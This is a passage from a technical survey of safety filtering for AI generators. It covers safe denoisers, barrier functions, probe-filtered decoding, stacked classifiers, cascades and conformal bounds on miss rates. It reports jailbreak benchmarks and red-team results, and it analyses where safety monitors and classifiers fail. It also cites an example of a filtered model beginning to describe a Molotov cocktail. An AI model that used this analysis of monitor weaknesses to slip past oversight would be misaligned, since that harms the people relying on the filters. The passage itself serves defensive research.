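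As a simple example, suppose each image is described by a single number. The safe images behind x average 0, the unsafe ones average 10, and q is 20%. The ordinary estimate is 2, ω is 0.25, and the correction brings the estimate to 0, the safe average. Now suppose q comes from a classifier that recognises only half of the unsafe images. Then q is put at 10%, ω is 1/9, and the corrected estimate is 1.1. The missed images still affect the estimate, and their weight in the average has risen from 10% to 11%.

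In a two-dimensional demonstration, Kim and colleagues also varied the weight ω. When they halved the correct value, some samples still landed in the unsafe region, and when they doubled it, the samples avoided both the unsafe region and the safe area around it. An error in ω thus has much the same effect as a badly chosen threshold.

### Replacing the classifier with unsafe examples

The formula needs quantities that nobody can compute exactly for a real image model, so the practical algorithm makes several approximations:

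- The pretrained model supplies D, which it has learned imperfectly.
- A few hundred or a few thousand unsafe images stand in for all unsafe images. The sampler averages them, giving most weight to those that could most plausibly lie behind the current noisy image.
- The exact odds would require a pass over billions of safe training images at every step. The algorithm instead measures how close the noisy image is to the unsafe examples and multiplies by a constant that the developer tunes.
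- The correction applies only in the early steps, because later on an average of unsafe images interferes with fine detail.

The proof covers the formula but not this algorithm, which uses the example set instead of a classifier during sampling. If the sampler is heading for an unsafe image unlike any of the examples, the measured closeness is almost zero, and so is the correction. A gap in the examples therefore has the same effect as a classifier confidently labeling an unsafe image safe. Raising the tuned constant helps little because it multiplies a number near zero. Adding examples does help, and 3,000 of them added only 0.07 seconds to the 4.22 seconds that one setup took per image.

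The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three sets of prompts that other researchers had designed to get nude images past existing defences. Kim and colleagues added their method to two older ones, SLD and SAFREE, which steer generation away from unwanted concepts described in words. The table gives the share of images that showed nudity.

| Prompt set | SLD | SLD + safe denoiser | SAFREE | SAFREE + safe denoiser |
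|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 48.1% | 35.4% | 27.8% | 12.7% |
| UnlearnDiff | 62.9% | 52.6% | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 88.1% | 48.1% | 60.1% | 46.9% |

The largest gain was on MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts don't mention nudity explicitly and so contain few words that word-based methods can use. Even there, nearly half of the images showed nudity.

A classifier called NudeNet was used both to pick the 515 unsafe examples and to count the failures, with the same cut-off score of 0.6. Any kind of nudity that NudeNet overlooks would be missing from both the examples and the failure count.

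The safe denoiser worked less well with broader definitions of "unsafe". In a test on seven kinds of harm with 3,000 examples, adding it to SAFREE lowered the average score for inappropriate content only from 0.153 to 0.144, and the scores for illegal activity and shocking content went up. It did much better with a narrow target. When the unwanted images were Chihuahuas, the share of images that a classifier recognised as Chihuahuas fell from 68% to zero. When the unwanted images were women's faces, their share of one generator's output fell only from 64% to 55.6%. This fits the assumption behind the example set, that unsafe images are a small part of what the model produces.

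### The same correction for text

*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) adapts the formula to language models that write by diffusion. These models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time over many steps. The method again assumes that the training data divide into a safe part and a much smaller unsafe part.

Closeness to an example is harder to define for text. Under the exact formula, an example counts only if it matches every word the model has already filled in. After a few steps, no example would match the draft, and the correction would vanish. Yusuf and colleagues therefore let examples with mismatched words keep a little weight. They also average the examples position by position, which discards information about which words occur together. That could matter if the harm comes from a combination of words.

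They tested the method on toxic prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The share of unsafe continuations fell from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM, and from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA, a more capable model. Both results used examples from the same collection as the test prompts. When the examples came from ToxiGen, a different collection of toxic text, LLaDA's rate fell only to 17.6%, less than half the earlier reduction.

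The results against jailbreaks were more uneven. On LLaDA-1.5, the method cut the success rate of the PAD attack from 43.6% to 29.0%, but it cut that of the DIJA attack only from 64.3% to 62.8%. DIJA surrounds the blanks with harmful text, so the model has to write something harmful to stay consistent with that text.

On the same prompts without either attack, the share of harmful responses fell from 5.2% to 3.2%, but refusals also fell, from 83% to 6%. The judge rated most of the responses that replaced refusals as harmless. It is hard to know how much to trust that rating, since Yusuf and colleagues warn that their automatic judges may be sensitive to style. They describe the method as "not a safety certificate" and say that it depends on how well the examples cover the unwanted text.

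### When to steer

The early time window began as a rule of thumb, which Kim, Kim and Park (2026) try to justify mathematically in *Safety-Guided Flow*. They show that the safe denoiser and a related method, Shielded Diffusion, both amount to a force that repels the sample from unsafe examples. They take a function h that is positive for safe outputs and negative for unsafe ones. They assume that, near the boundary between the two, the repelling force always raises h at some minimum rate, and the model's own movement changes h at a rate of at most L times the absolute value of h.

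On the unsafe side of the boundary, the model's own movement can make a violation grow exponentially, so an early push achieves more than a late one of the same size. By the theorem, steering should therefore come early. It can stop once the unsteered model would stay in the safe region.

The argument is weaker on the safe side, where the same assumption allows the model to pull samples back towards the boundary and gradually undo an early push. Suppose a sample starts on the boundary, the repelling force raises h at a steady rate of 1, and the model lowers h at a rate equal to its current value. By time 0.9, h has reached about 0.59, but the theorem as stated guarantees 1.46. The first assumption also rules out gaps in the examples, because an unsafe region with no examples nearby exerts no force. In a small two-dimensional test, stopping early did bring the samples slightly closer to the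 target distribution than steering throughout.

### Constraints that a formula can define

*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) borrows a technique from robotics that gives a much stronger guarantee. The developer supplies a smooth function h, called a barrier function, that is zero or positive for acceptable outputs and negative for all others.

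Sampling starts from random noise, which almost always violates the constraint. The method therefore begins with a relaxed requirement, h(x) + ε ≥ 0, where ε is large enough to cover the initial violation, and shrinks ε to zero by the last step. If the noise has h = −16, for example, h must be at least −16 at the start, −8 halfway through and 0 at the end. At each step, the sampler draws its random noise, calculates where the ordinary step would land, and adds the smallest correction that keeps the sample within the current limit.

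Write H for h + ε. The correction has to ensure that

H_next ≥ (1 − aΔ) × H_now

where Δ is the step size and a is a positive constant with aΔ at most 1. If H is not negative now, it can't be negative after the step. It starts at zero or above, so it also ends there, and by then ε is zero and h itself meets the constraint. The proof holds for every possible draw of the noise.

The proof does not quite cover the algorithm that Gadginmath and colleagues ran. The exact condition is usually too hard to solve, so at each step they replace h with a straight-line approximation, and they have no general bound on how large the accumulated error could get. In their main experiments, however, every final sample satisfied its constraint. In one test, the sampler had to place a given picture of a window at a fixed position in generated bedrooms. In another, a robot arm had to push a block without jerky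 movements. The ordinary sampler broke the smoothness limit an average of 14 times per episode, while the steered one never broke it in 100 episodes and got the same task score.

In the bedroom test, switching the correction off for the last 5% of the sampling process made no visible difference. Switching it off for the last 30% lost fine details of the window, and switching it off for the last 60% largely broke the constraint. The safe denoiser steers only about the first 22% of the process, so it is probably better at preventing a type of scene than a harmful detail.

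### A classifier as the barrier function

The constraints in those experiments are all formulas, and nobody has a formula for harmful imagery. A classifier is the obvious substitute, with h set to τ − t, so that h is positive whenever the score t is below the threshold τ. Gadginmath and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments with neural classifiers and with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. It failed on several occasions, though they don't report how many. The classifiers sometimes scored unsafe samples as confidently safe. In those cases h was already well above zero, so the filter, which makes the smallest sufficient correction, made none.

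The theorem still holds in such a case. Gadginmath and colleagues write that it guarantees membership in the specified set, "not that this set captures the intended notion of safety".

When the classifier does recognise an output as unsafe, the smallest correction tends to leave it only just inside the limit, as happened in a physics test where the final h was about zero. Resampling would replace it with a new output, which would usually score well below the threshold. Of the 1,000 outputs in the introductory table, the classifier flags 64 and misses 5 unsafe ones. With resampling, 0.53% of delivered outputs are unsafe. Suppose steering moves each of the 64 to just below the threshold, and 40% of them are still unsafe there. About 31 of the 1,000 delivered outputs are then unsafe, or 3.1%, nearly six times the share under resampling.

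The true figure could be higher or lower than 40%. One reason for pessimism is that the correction follows the classifier's gradient, as many attacks on classifiers do. It finds the smallest change that lowers the score, and that change may not remove the harm.

Many large image generators run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end, which adds a practical difficulty. When Gadginmath and colleagues tried the window test on such a model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the window came out blurred and in the wrong colours. They attribute this to the decoder, which cannot be exactly inverted. But the proof would also hold for the decoded image if every step met its condition exactly, so the straight-line approximation probably contributed too. A neural classifier would make that approximation less accurate in the same way.

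### Judging a text before it is finished

Most language models write one token at a time without revising, so a steering method has to judge a response before it is complete. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network, called a probe, to do this. The probe reads the language model's internal activations after each candidate token and predicts how likely the finished response is to be unsafe if the model continues as usual. If the predicted risk is above a limit, the system discards the token and draws others from the model, up to 40 in all. The first token to pass is an exact draw from the model's distribution with all tokens that exceed the limit removed, so the method is resampling applied to tokens instead of whole responses.

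If the probe is perfect and at least one token always passes, the chance of an unsafe response never exceeds the limit or the chance without the filter. A perfect probe gives the exact risk at each point, but it can't predict how a particular response will end. If 20% of the continuations from some point are unsafe, the probe gives a risk of 20%, and a filter with a 50% limit lets the response continue.

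With an imperfect probe, filtering token by token can let through more unsafe responses than resampling whole responses. Suppose a response is equally likely to start with A or B, and the probe accepts both. After B, every continuation is safe and the probe accepts it. After A, the probe rejects 90% of continuations, and 20% of those it accepts are unsafe. If the system restarts from the beginning after each rejection, only one in eleven delivered responses starts with A, and 1.8% of all delivered responses are unsafe. If it redraws only the latest token, half of the delivered responses still start with A, and 10% of all delivered responses are unsafe.

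To set the limit, Einbinder and colleagues take about 1,000 held-out responses, keep the safe ones and record the highest risk that the probe predicted at any point in each. They then choose the lowest limit that would have interrupted no more than a chosen share of these safe responses. With 860 safe responses and a target of 5%, the limit may interrupt at most 42. The guarantee holds for any probe, however poor, if new safe responses resemble the ones in the calibration set. But it covers only unnecessary interventions, the equivalent of false positives. A poor probe needs a higher limit to meet the same target, so it misses more unsafe responses.

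The test results show how much intervention it took to improve safety. The figures below give the share of outputs that were unsafe on two sets of prompts, with standard errors of one to three percentage points.

| Target for safe responses disturbed | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 16% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | 13.5% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| 45% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 65% | 4% | 7.5% |
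| 85% | 4% | 5% |

A developer who let the filter disturb only 5% of safe responses would have seen no measurable gain in safety. Cutting the unsafe share by more than half on HH-RLHF required letting it disturb up to 45%. The filter changes a response's wording instead of refusing, so a disturbed response may still be good, and this does less harm than refusing 45% of safe requests. The same language model labelled the probe's training data and judged these results. The researchers checked 280 of its labels and agreed with 91%.

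Einbinder and colleagues also measured the probe's accuracy on each quarter of a response by averaging its predictions over that quarter and applying a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the share of unsafe responses the probe missed.

| Part of the response | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 30% | 22% | 47% |
| Second quarter | 25% | 22% | 29% |
| Third quarter | 22% | 22% | 34% |
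| Last quarter | 31% | 24% | 41% |

On BeaverTails, judging a response from its first quarter alone is clearly harder than judging it from the second, but on PKU-SafeRLHF there is no difference. The miss rate rises again in the last quarter, when the probe has processed nearly the whole response, so early judgement explains only some of the errors. Because a single high prediction is enough to reject a token, the filter has many chances to catch an unsafe response, but also many to disturb a safe one. This is why the calibration uses the highest prediction in each response.

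A late warning may be of little use, since the system can't take back tokens it has already accepted. If the probe rejects all 40 candidates, the system uses the one with the lowest predicted risk and carries on. This happened in fewer than 10% of responses at most settings, but in about 70% on HH-RLHF at the 85% target.

The filter can also turn a safe response into an unsafe one. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks how to make a Molotov cocktail. The unfiltered model declines and suggests reading about the history of the term. The filtered response starts with the same words, but after the filter intervenes, it says the information is for educational purposes and begins to describe the device.

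Einbinder and colleagues apply the threshold-band argument to the probe's errors, but it fails here too when the probe confidently scores an unsafe response as safe. They also added random noise to the probe's predictions. With noise twice as large as the normal variation in the predictions, 94.5% of responses on HH-RLHF were safe, about the same as without noise, while on PKU-SafeRLHF the figure fell from 93.5% to 87.5%. Because the noise is redrawn at every token, the filter has repeated chances to catch an unsafe response. But if the probe has never learned to recognise a type of harm, its score can stay low throughout the response.

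## When several classifiers check the same output

Developers often add a second classifier, hoping it will catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining their results and on how often both miss the same outputs. If two classifiers each miss 5% of unsafe outputs, a filter that blocks whatever either one flags could miss from 0% to 5% of them.

### Two classifiers, two rules

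Suppose the classifiers have false negative rates β₁ and β₂ and false positive rates α₁ and α₂. If the filter blocks an output when either classifier flags it, an unsafe output gets through only if both miss it. If the errors are independent, meaning that one classifier's mistake says nothing about whether the other makes one too, the combined rates are

β = β₁β₂ and α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)

If the filter blocks an output only when both flag it, the formulas swap:

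β = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) and α = α₁α₂

To account for shared misses, let c be the fraction of the first classifier's misses that the second also misses. Both classifiers then miss a fraction β₁c of unsafe outputs, so the combined β is β₁c under the either-flags rule and β₁ + β₂ − β₁c under the both-flag rule. If the misses are independent, c = β₂. Shared false alarms can be handled the same way. The table compares independent errors with the case where half of each classifier's errors are shared by the other, for two classifiers that each miss 5% of unsafe outputs and flag 2% of safe ones.

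| Rule | β, independent | β, half shared | α, independent | α, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 5% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Block if either flags | 0.25% | 2.5% | 3.96% | 3% |
| Block only if both flag | 9.75% | 7.5% | 0.04% | 1% |

Under the either-flags rule, if two classifiers share half their misses, β is ten times what it would be if their errors were independent. The second classifier still halves the miss rate, and Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that correlation shrinks the gain from an extra safeguard without removing it. But the second classifier also adds false alarms, so a developer who wants to keep α at 2% has to raise both thresholds, which brings back some of the misses.

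Researchers usually report the overlap as a correlation φ between the two classifiers' misses, and the joint miss rate is then

β₁β₂ + φ√(β₁(1 − β₁)β₂(1 − β₂))

In the half-shared case, φ is 0.47. A low φ can be misleading when the two classifiers' miss rates differ. If one classifier misses 1% of unsafe outputs and the other misses 10%, φ cannot exceed 0.30, and at 0.30 the weaker classifier catches none of the unsafe outputs that the stronger one misses.

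### How often real classifiers miss the same things

The usual argument for layering safeguards depends on their failing independently. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), each safety technique fails with probability 0.1, so ten independent techniques all fail at once in one case in ten billion.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the assumption that errors are independent on classifiers that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as classifiers each missed 59 of them, or 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, both models would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they both missed 29 actions, or 5.2%. About half of the actions that one model missed were also missed by the other, as in the worked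 example.

Pairing one of these models with a list of 174 text patterns worked much better. The patterns alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Using language models from different companies made little difference to how much their errors overlapped.

A classifier's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the others. Extra patterns for cloud systems cut the pattern list's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught none of the actions that any three of the language models had let through beyond those the list already caught. The pattern list's near-independence may not hold elsewhere. On another team's collection of risky code, where every classifier missed most cases, the list was only about halfway between full overlap and independence. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in these tests, and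 Yang says the tests detected no correlation for the pattern list but did not establish independence.

Two classifiers can miss the same unsafe outputs because those outputs are hard to judge. Suppose 10% of unsafe outputs are hard, each classifier independently misses half of the hard ones, and neither misses any of the others. Each classifier then misses 5% of all unsafe outputs, and both miss 2.5%. A third classifier of the same kind would cut this to 1.25%. But if the first two miss the same 2.5% because of a gap in their training data, a third classifier trained on that data may catch none of it. The overlap between two classifiers therefore doesn't determine how much a third will help. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap between language models, depending on how he measured it.

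False alarms can also add up faster than expected. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards and predicted from their separate results that the system would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. One complication is that some safeguards alter the prompt, so the ones that run later no longer receive the input they were tested on.

### Majority voting

With three independent classifiers that each miss 5% of unsafe outputs and flag 2% of safe ones, a majority vote reduces both errors. An unsafe output gets through only if at least two classifiers miss it, so

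β = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73%

and the same calculation gives an α of 0.12%. If the misses instead come from the hard 10% described above, the vote doesn't reduce them at all. Each classifier accepts a hard output half the time, and so does a majority of three, which leaves β at 5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of nine language models provides. The models had to decide how two sentences relate logically, for instance whether one contradicts the other. For k judges with an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

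k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel.

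A vote can even make accepted outputs less safe. Iyengar gives the exact condition for this on a single task, which corresponds to a single prompt here. Let β₁ and α₁ be the error rates of one classifier chosen at random from a pool, and βₖ and αₖ those of a majority vote among k such choices. The vote lowers the precision of acceptance, the share of accepted outputs that are safe, exactly when

βₖ / β₁ > (1 − αₖ) / (1 − α₁)

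The left side is the factor by which voting increases the acceptance of unsafe outputs, and the right side is the factor for safe outputs. A panel's vote is more likely than a single classifier to match the verdict of most of the pool, even when that verdict is wrong. Suppose 10% of unsafe outputs are each accepted by 60% of the classifiers, and the rest by none. A single classifier accepts 6% of unsafe outputs on average, but a very large panel accepts the full 10%, so the left side is 1.67. If a single classifier already accepts 98% of safe outputs, the right side can't exceed 1.02, so voting increases the proportion of accepted outputs that are unsafe.

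A rise in β doesn't necessarily lower precision when single classifiers reject many safe outputs. In one of Iyengar's examples, voting raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 47% to 60%, but it also raises the rate for right answers from 60% to 100%, so precision improves from 46.0% to 52.6%.

Iyengar checked the condition on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using eight language models as judges. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing a single call with a vote among nine, each to a randomly chosen judge, multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.052 and that of right answers by 1.026. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, but by so little that the average barely changed. On the GPQA science questions, the vote reduced the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter, and precision rose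 on 86% of questions.

This evidence comes from mathematics and science, not safety. A single judge accepted about half of the wrong MATH-500 answers, a far higher miss rate than a usable safety classifier would have, so the size of the effect may be different for safety classifiers. A developer can check directly whether classifiers share errors by counting how many of the unsafe outputs that one classifier misses are also missed by most of the others.

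### Cascades

A cascade, in which a cheap classifier passes suspicious outputs to a stronger one, blocks an output only if both stages flag it, so it is the both-flag rule at a lower cost. If β₂ is the share of the unsafe outputs reaching the second stage that it misses, then

β = β₁ + (1 − β₁)β₂

This can never be lower than β₁. The second stage doesn't check outputs that the first stage accepts, so even a perfect second stage can't catch any harmful ones among them.

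Developers therefore set the first stage to flag generously. Suppose it misses 1% of unsafe outputs and flags 10% of safe ones, while the second stage misses 5% and flags 2%. If their errors are independent, the cascade misses 5.95% of unsafe outputs and has a false positive rate of 0.2%. Replacing the second stage with a perfect one would only reduce β to 1%. The low false positive rate depends on the stages making different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) notes that stages built from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, and that a second stage that repeats the first one's errors adds nothing.

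A weak first stage can make a cascade pointless. *WebOverlay* (2026) describes a cascade for finding pop-ups and banners on web pages. To keep 95% of them, the first stage had to send 89% of all pages to the next stage, which saved very little. When it sent 36% of pages, it missed 40% of the pop-ups and banners.

Some cascades let the first stage block outputs by itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a cascade that looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. A probe reads Gemini's internal activations and scores each prompt. The system accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and asks a language model about the rest. With the language model judging under 10% of prompts, the cascade missed fewer harmful ones than the language model did alone. This is possible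 because the probe can flag prompts that the language model would have accepted. However, the error bars were wide and overlapped for most of the settings compared.

The cascade can't catch harmful prompts that its first stage scores below the lower threshold, and the share missed this way can change with the type of input. One probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 10% of short harmful prompts but 88% of very long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the very long ones. If that probe had been the first stage, with the same threshold for passing prompts on, most of the very long harmful prompts would never have reached Flash.

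Widening the band of scores sent to the second stage helps only if the wider band includes more of the first stage's misses. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared bands extending 0.05 and 0.15 either side of the threshold. On four of five datasets, F1 changed by no more than a few thousandths. This could be because the first stage's misses scored too far from the threshold for either band to include them, or because the second stage is no better than the first on borderline cases.

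If the last stage is a person, the miss rate depends on whether that person reviews the case. One of the language models in Yang's study often answered "review" instead of "block". It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if "review" counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't.

### Internal probes and external classifiers at Anthropic

The mechanism matters for safety classifiers too. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe that reads the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, separate language models that read the text. They set each classifier, and each combination, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so that none would look better just by refusing more. They then ran the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain dangerous information.

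The scores of the probe and the larger external classifier were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers. Averaging the log-odds from the probe and the larger classifier let through fewer harmful responses than either did alone. It also worked better than averaging the two external classifiers, which takes more compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. However, equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

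Their measure was rank correlation, which compares how two classifiers order all the exchanges but doesn't count the harmful ones that both miss. Two classifiers that order most exchanges differently could still give their lowest scores to the same harmful ones. The probe also learned from the same training exchanges as the external classifiers, with labels from another Anthropic classifier, so all of them could miss a type of harm that is absent from those exchanges.

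The final system uses this pairing in a cascade. The probe checks every exchange while Claude writes the response. This takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. If the probe's score passes a threshold, an external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too. The system then adds 0.55 times the probe's log-odds to 0.45 times the external classifier's and compares the total with a second threshold. For example, if the probe scores an exchange at 0.9 and the external classifier scores it at 0.2, the combined score is 0.64 when converted back to a probability. A plain cascade would use only the external classifier's 0.2 at this stage.

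During a month of testing on production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the external classifier, and the whole system flagged only 0.05%. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were therefore flagged, so the probe could raise many false alarms without causing many refusals. The cascade used about an eighth of the computing power of Anthropic's earlier one, which used a small language model for screening. But the external classifier did not check the other 94.5% of exchanges, so it could not correct the probe's misses there.

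Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on this system, compared with five in 569,000 on the earlier cascade. At the earlier rate, they would have found between one and two, so these counts are too small to show that the new cascade misses less, although it clearly uses less compute.

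## Which guarantees survive an imperfect classifier

The strongest theoretical results on safe generation assume an oracle that is never wrong. Most of their guarantees no longer hold when an imperfect classifier replaces the oracle, but labelled examples can restore a weaker guarantee. With a few hundred outputs that people have marked as unsafe, a developer can bound the average miss rate of any classifier, however poor, provided that the unsafe outputs it encounters in deployment resemble the labelled ones.

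### Learning from a perfect oracle

A generator trained only on safe examples can still produce unsafe outputs, as the bell curve fitted to filtered data did. To prevent this, *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) lets the learning algorithm query an oracle about whether particular outputs are invalid (here, unsafe).

The learner starts with a family of candidate generators and real examples, all of them safe. It must find a generator whose outputs are unsafe with probability at most ε₂ and whose fit to the data is within ε₁ of that of the best completely safe candidate. A "proper" learner must choose this generator from the family. For outputs of d bits, Hanneke and colleagues construct a case where a proper learner needs exponentially many queries, at least 2^Ω(d).

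A simpler example from the same paper shows why. Every candidate outputs 0 half the time and its own special number the other half. The real data are all zeros, and only one of the special numbers is safe. The data don't reveal which one, so with a million candidates the learner needs about 500,000 queries on average.

An "improper" learner can return a generator from outside the family, such as one that always outputs 0. The learner picks the candidate that best fits the data among those that can't produce any output already known to be unsafe. It then samples from that candidate and queries the oracle on each sample. If none is unsafe, it returns the candidate. Otherwise, it adds the unsafe samples to its list and picks again. If it hasn't succeeded after a set number of rounds, it takes the candidate from a random round, keeps only the outputs that some later candidate could also have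 produced, and replaces the rest with a known safe output. Later candidates had to avoid the unsafe outputs found by then, so they share few unsafe outputs with the earlier one. The number of queries grows only as M² log|Q| / (ε₁²ε₂), where |Q| is the number of candidates and M is the largest possible loss on one example.

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, found that ordinary maximum-likelihood training needs no queries if the data are all safe and the model family contains their true distribution. A candidate model that assigns probability to outputs that never occur in the safe data must assign less to those that do, and enough data will reveal this. Text from the open web doesn't meet these conditions, since it contains unsafe material and no model reproduces its distribution exactly.

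In the other situation, the rule that separates safe from unsafe outputs belongs to a known class of limited complexity, measured by its VC dimension D, the largest number of outputs that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. The learner trains a generator as usual, has the oracle label a sample of its outputs, fits a rule that agrees with the labels, and restricts the generator to what the rule accepts. This is a safety filter with unlimited resampling, and it provably works with D/(γε₂) queries, apart from logarithmic factors, where γ is the smallest share of safe outputs that any candidate produces. The number of queries depends on γ because restricting a generator scales up the probability of everything that remains, including unsafe outputs that the rule misses, just as dividing by s does in uβ/s. If only 1% of the outputs are safe, the method needs about 100 times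 as many queries as for a generator that is nearly always safe.

All of this depends on correct answers to the queries. If a classifier answers them, the guarantee covers only the outputs it would flag, and the algorithm does not limit the unsafe outputs that the classifier accepts. In the example with a million candidates, suppose the classifier misses just one of the 999,999 unsafe numbers. Two candidates now look completely safe and fit the data equally well, but one of them is unsafe half the time. This happens even though the classifier's miss rate over all the numbers is one in a million, because the search rejects the candidates whose unsafe outputs are flagged and keeps the one whose unsafe output is missed.

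### Bounding the miss rate with labelled examples

Conformal calibration is a statistical method for bounding how often a classifier misses unsafe outputs, without identifying which ones it misses. Suppose a developer uses the classifier to score 999 unsafe outputs that it was not trained on. The developer then sets the threshold at the 10th smallest score, and the filter accepts only outputs that score below it.

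If the generator produces a new unsafe output from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The filter misses the output only if its score is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only make a miss less likely.

With n unsafe examples and a target miss rate of δ, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. Since k has to be at least 1, δ can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). Even with the threshold at the lowest score, a new unsafe output has a one in n + 1 chance of scoring lower. The limit is 1% with 99 examples, and would be about 0.04% with the 2,447 injurious snippets in Redwood's test set. To certify a lower rate, a developer needs more examples, extra assumptions about the scores, or a filter that flags everything.

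The same bound holds for a poor classifier as for a good one, but the poor classifier produces more false positives. If its scores were random, the threshold would make it flag about 99% of all outputs, safe or unsafe. False positives also increase when a classifier gives even a few unsafe outputs very low scores. If ten of the 999 unsafe outputs score below 0.001, the threshold has to be below 0.001 too, and every safe output that scores above the threshold becomes a false positive.

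### What the bound averages over

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, so the true β can be higher for the set actually used. With 999 examples and the 10th smallest score, the true β exceeds 1% about 46% of the time. Using the 5th smallest score instead reduces this to about 3%.

The bound also holds only on average over prompts and kinds of harm. A classifier that catches every unsafe output in 90% of cases can miss 10% of the unsafe outputs in the remaining cases and still meet a 1% target. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that a guarantee for each prompt is impossible with finite data unless one makes strong assumptions. A developer can calibrate separately for each category of harm, but each category then needs its own examples, at least 99 for a 1% target. *Large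 language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) offers a more flexible way to cover chosen groups, though its guarantee is still an average over calibration sets.

The unsafe outputs produced in use must also come from the same source as the examples. A new jailbreak, a new generator, or further training against the classifier can break this condition.

The developer needs to know u to turn the bound on misses into a bound on unsafe deliveries. Under refuse on flag, the chance of an unsafe delivery is uβ, which is at most uδ. With u = 5% and δ = 1%, this bound is 0.05%, or 5 in 10,000 prompts. To bound the unsafe share of delivered outputs, the developer divides uδ by the share of outputs that the filter accepts, which they can measure without labels. If the filter accepts 75%, the bound on the unsafe share is about 0.07%.

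If the system allows up to N tries, the average risk is at most Nuδ, which is 0.5% for ten tries in this example. This bound grows with N, so it is useless when resampling is unlimited.

Certifying a very low rate of unsafe deliveries takes a lot of labelling. Guaranteeing a rate of r under refuse on flag requires δ to be r/u, which takes about u/r unsafe examples to establish. Finding that many in a random sample means labelling about 1/r outputs, regardless of u, so a guarantee of one in a million takes about a million labels.

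### A measured case from robotics

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested conformal thresholds on a simulated robot task. A planner steers a ball through a maze, and a filter scores each planned action and brakes instead if the score is too high. An action is a hazard if it would make the ball hit a wall or a block whose position changes each time.

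The filter works from a compressed version of the camera images and the ball's position and speed. The researchers compared compressions from three networks: one trained to predict what would happen next, one of the same kind with safety labels added to its training, and one trained on safety labels alone. They had 598 calibration hazards and a target of 2%, so they used the 11th smallest score.

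| Compression trained for | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Prediction and safety | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Safety | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters accepted close to 2% of hazards, as the theory predicts, but the prediction-only filter accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, because its compression had discarded information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes where moving the block turned a safe action into a hazard, this filter always gave both scenes the same verdict. The overall bound still held because the walls caused most of the hazards.

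The filters refused more safe actions when the target was stricter. At a target of 0.2%, close to the lowest that 598 examples allow, the safety-trained filter refused 28% of safe actions and the prediction-only filter refused 67%. Mootz and colleagues also prove that a filter that must accept or refuse similar cases as a group can avoid every hazard in the data only by refusing every safe action grouped with a hazard.

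The calibration data came from random actions, so the guarantee does not cover actions that a planner chooses. When the planner ran with the safety-trained filter, 6% of episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall, compared with 37% without a filter. Each episode could include up to 60 actions, so even a valid bound of 2% per hazardous action would not have limited failures to 2% of episodes.

### Applications to language models

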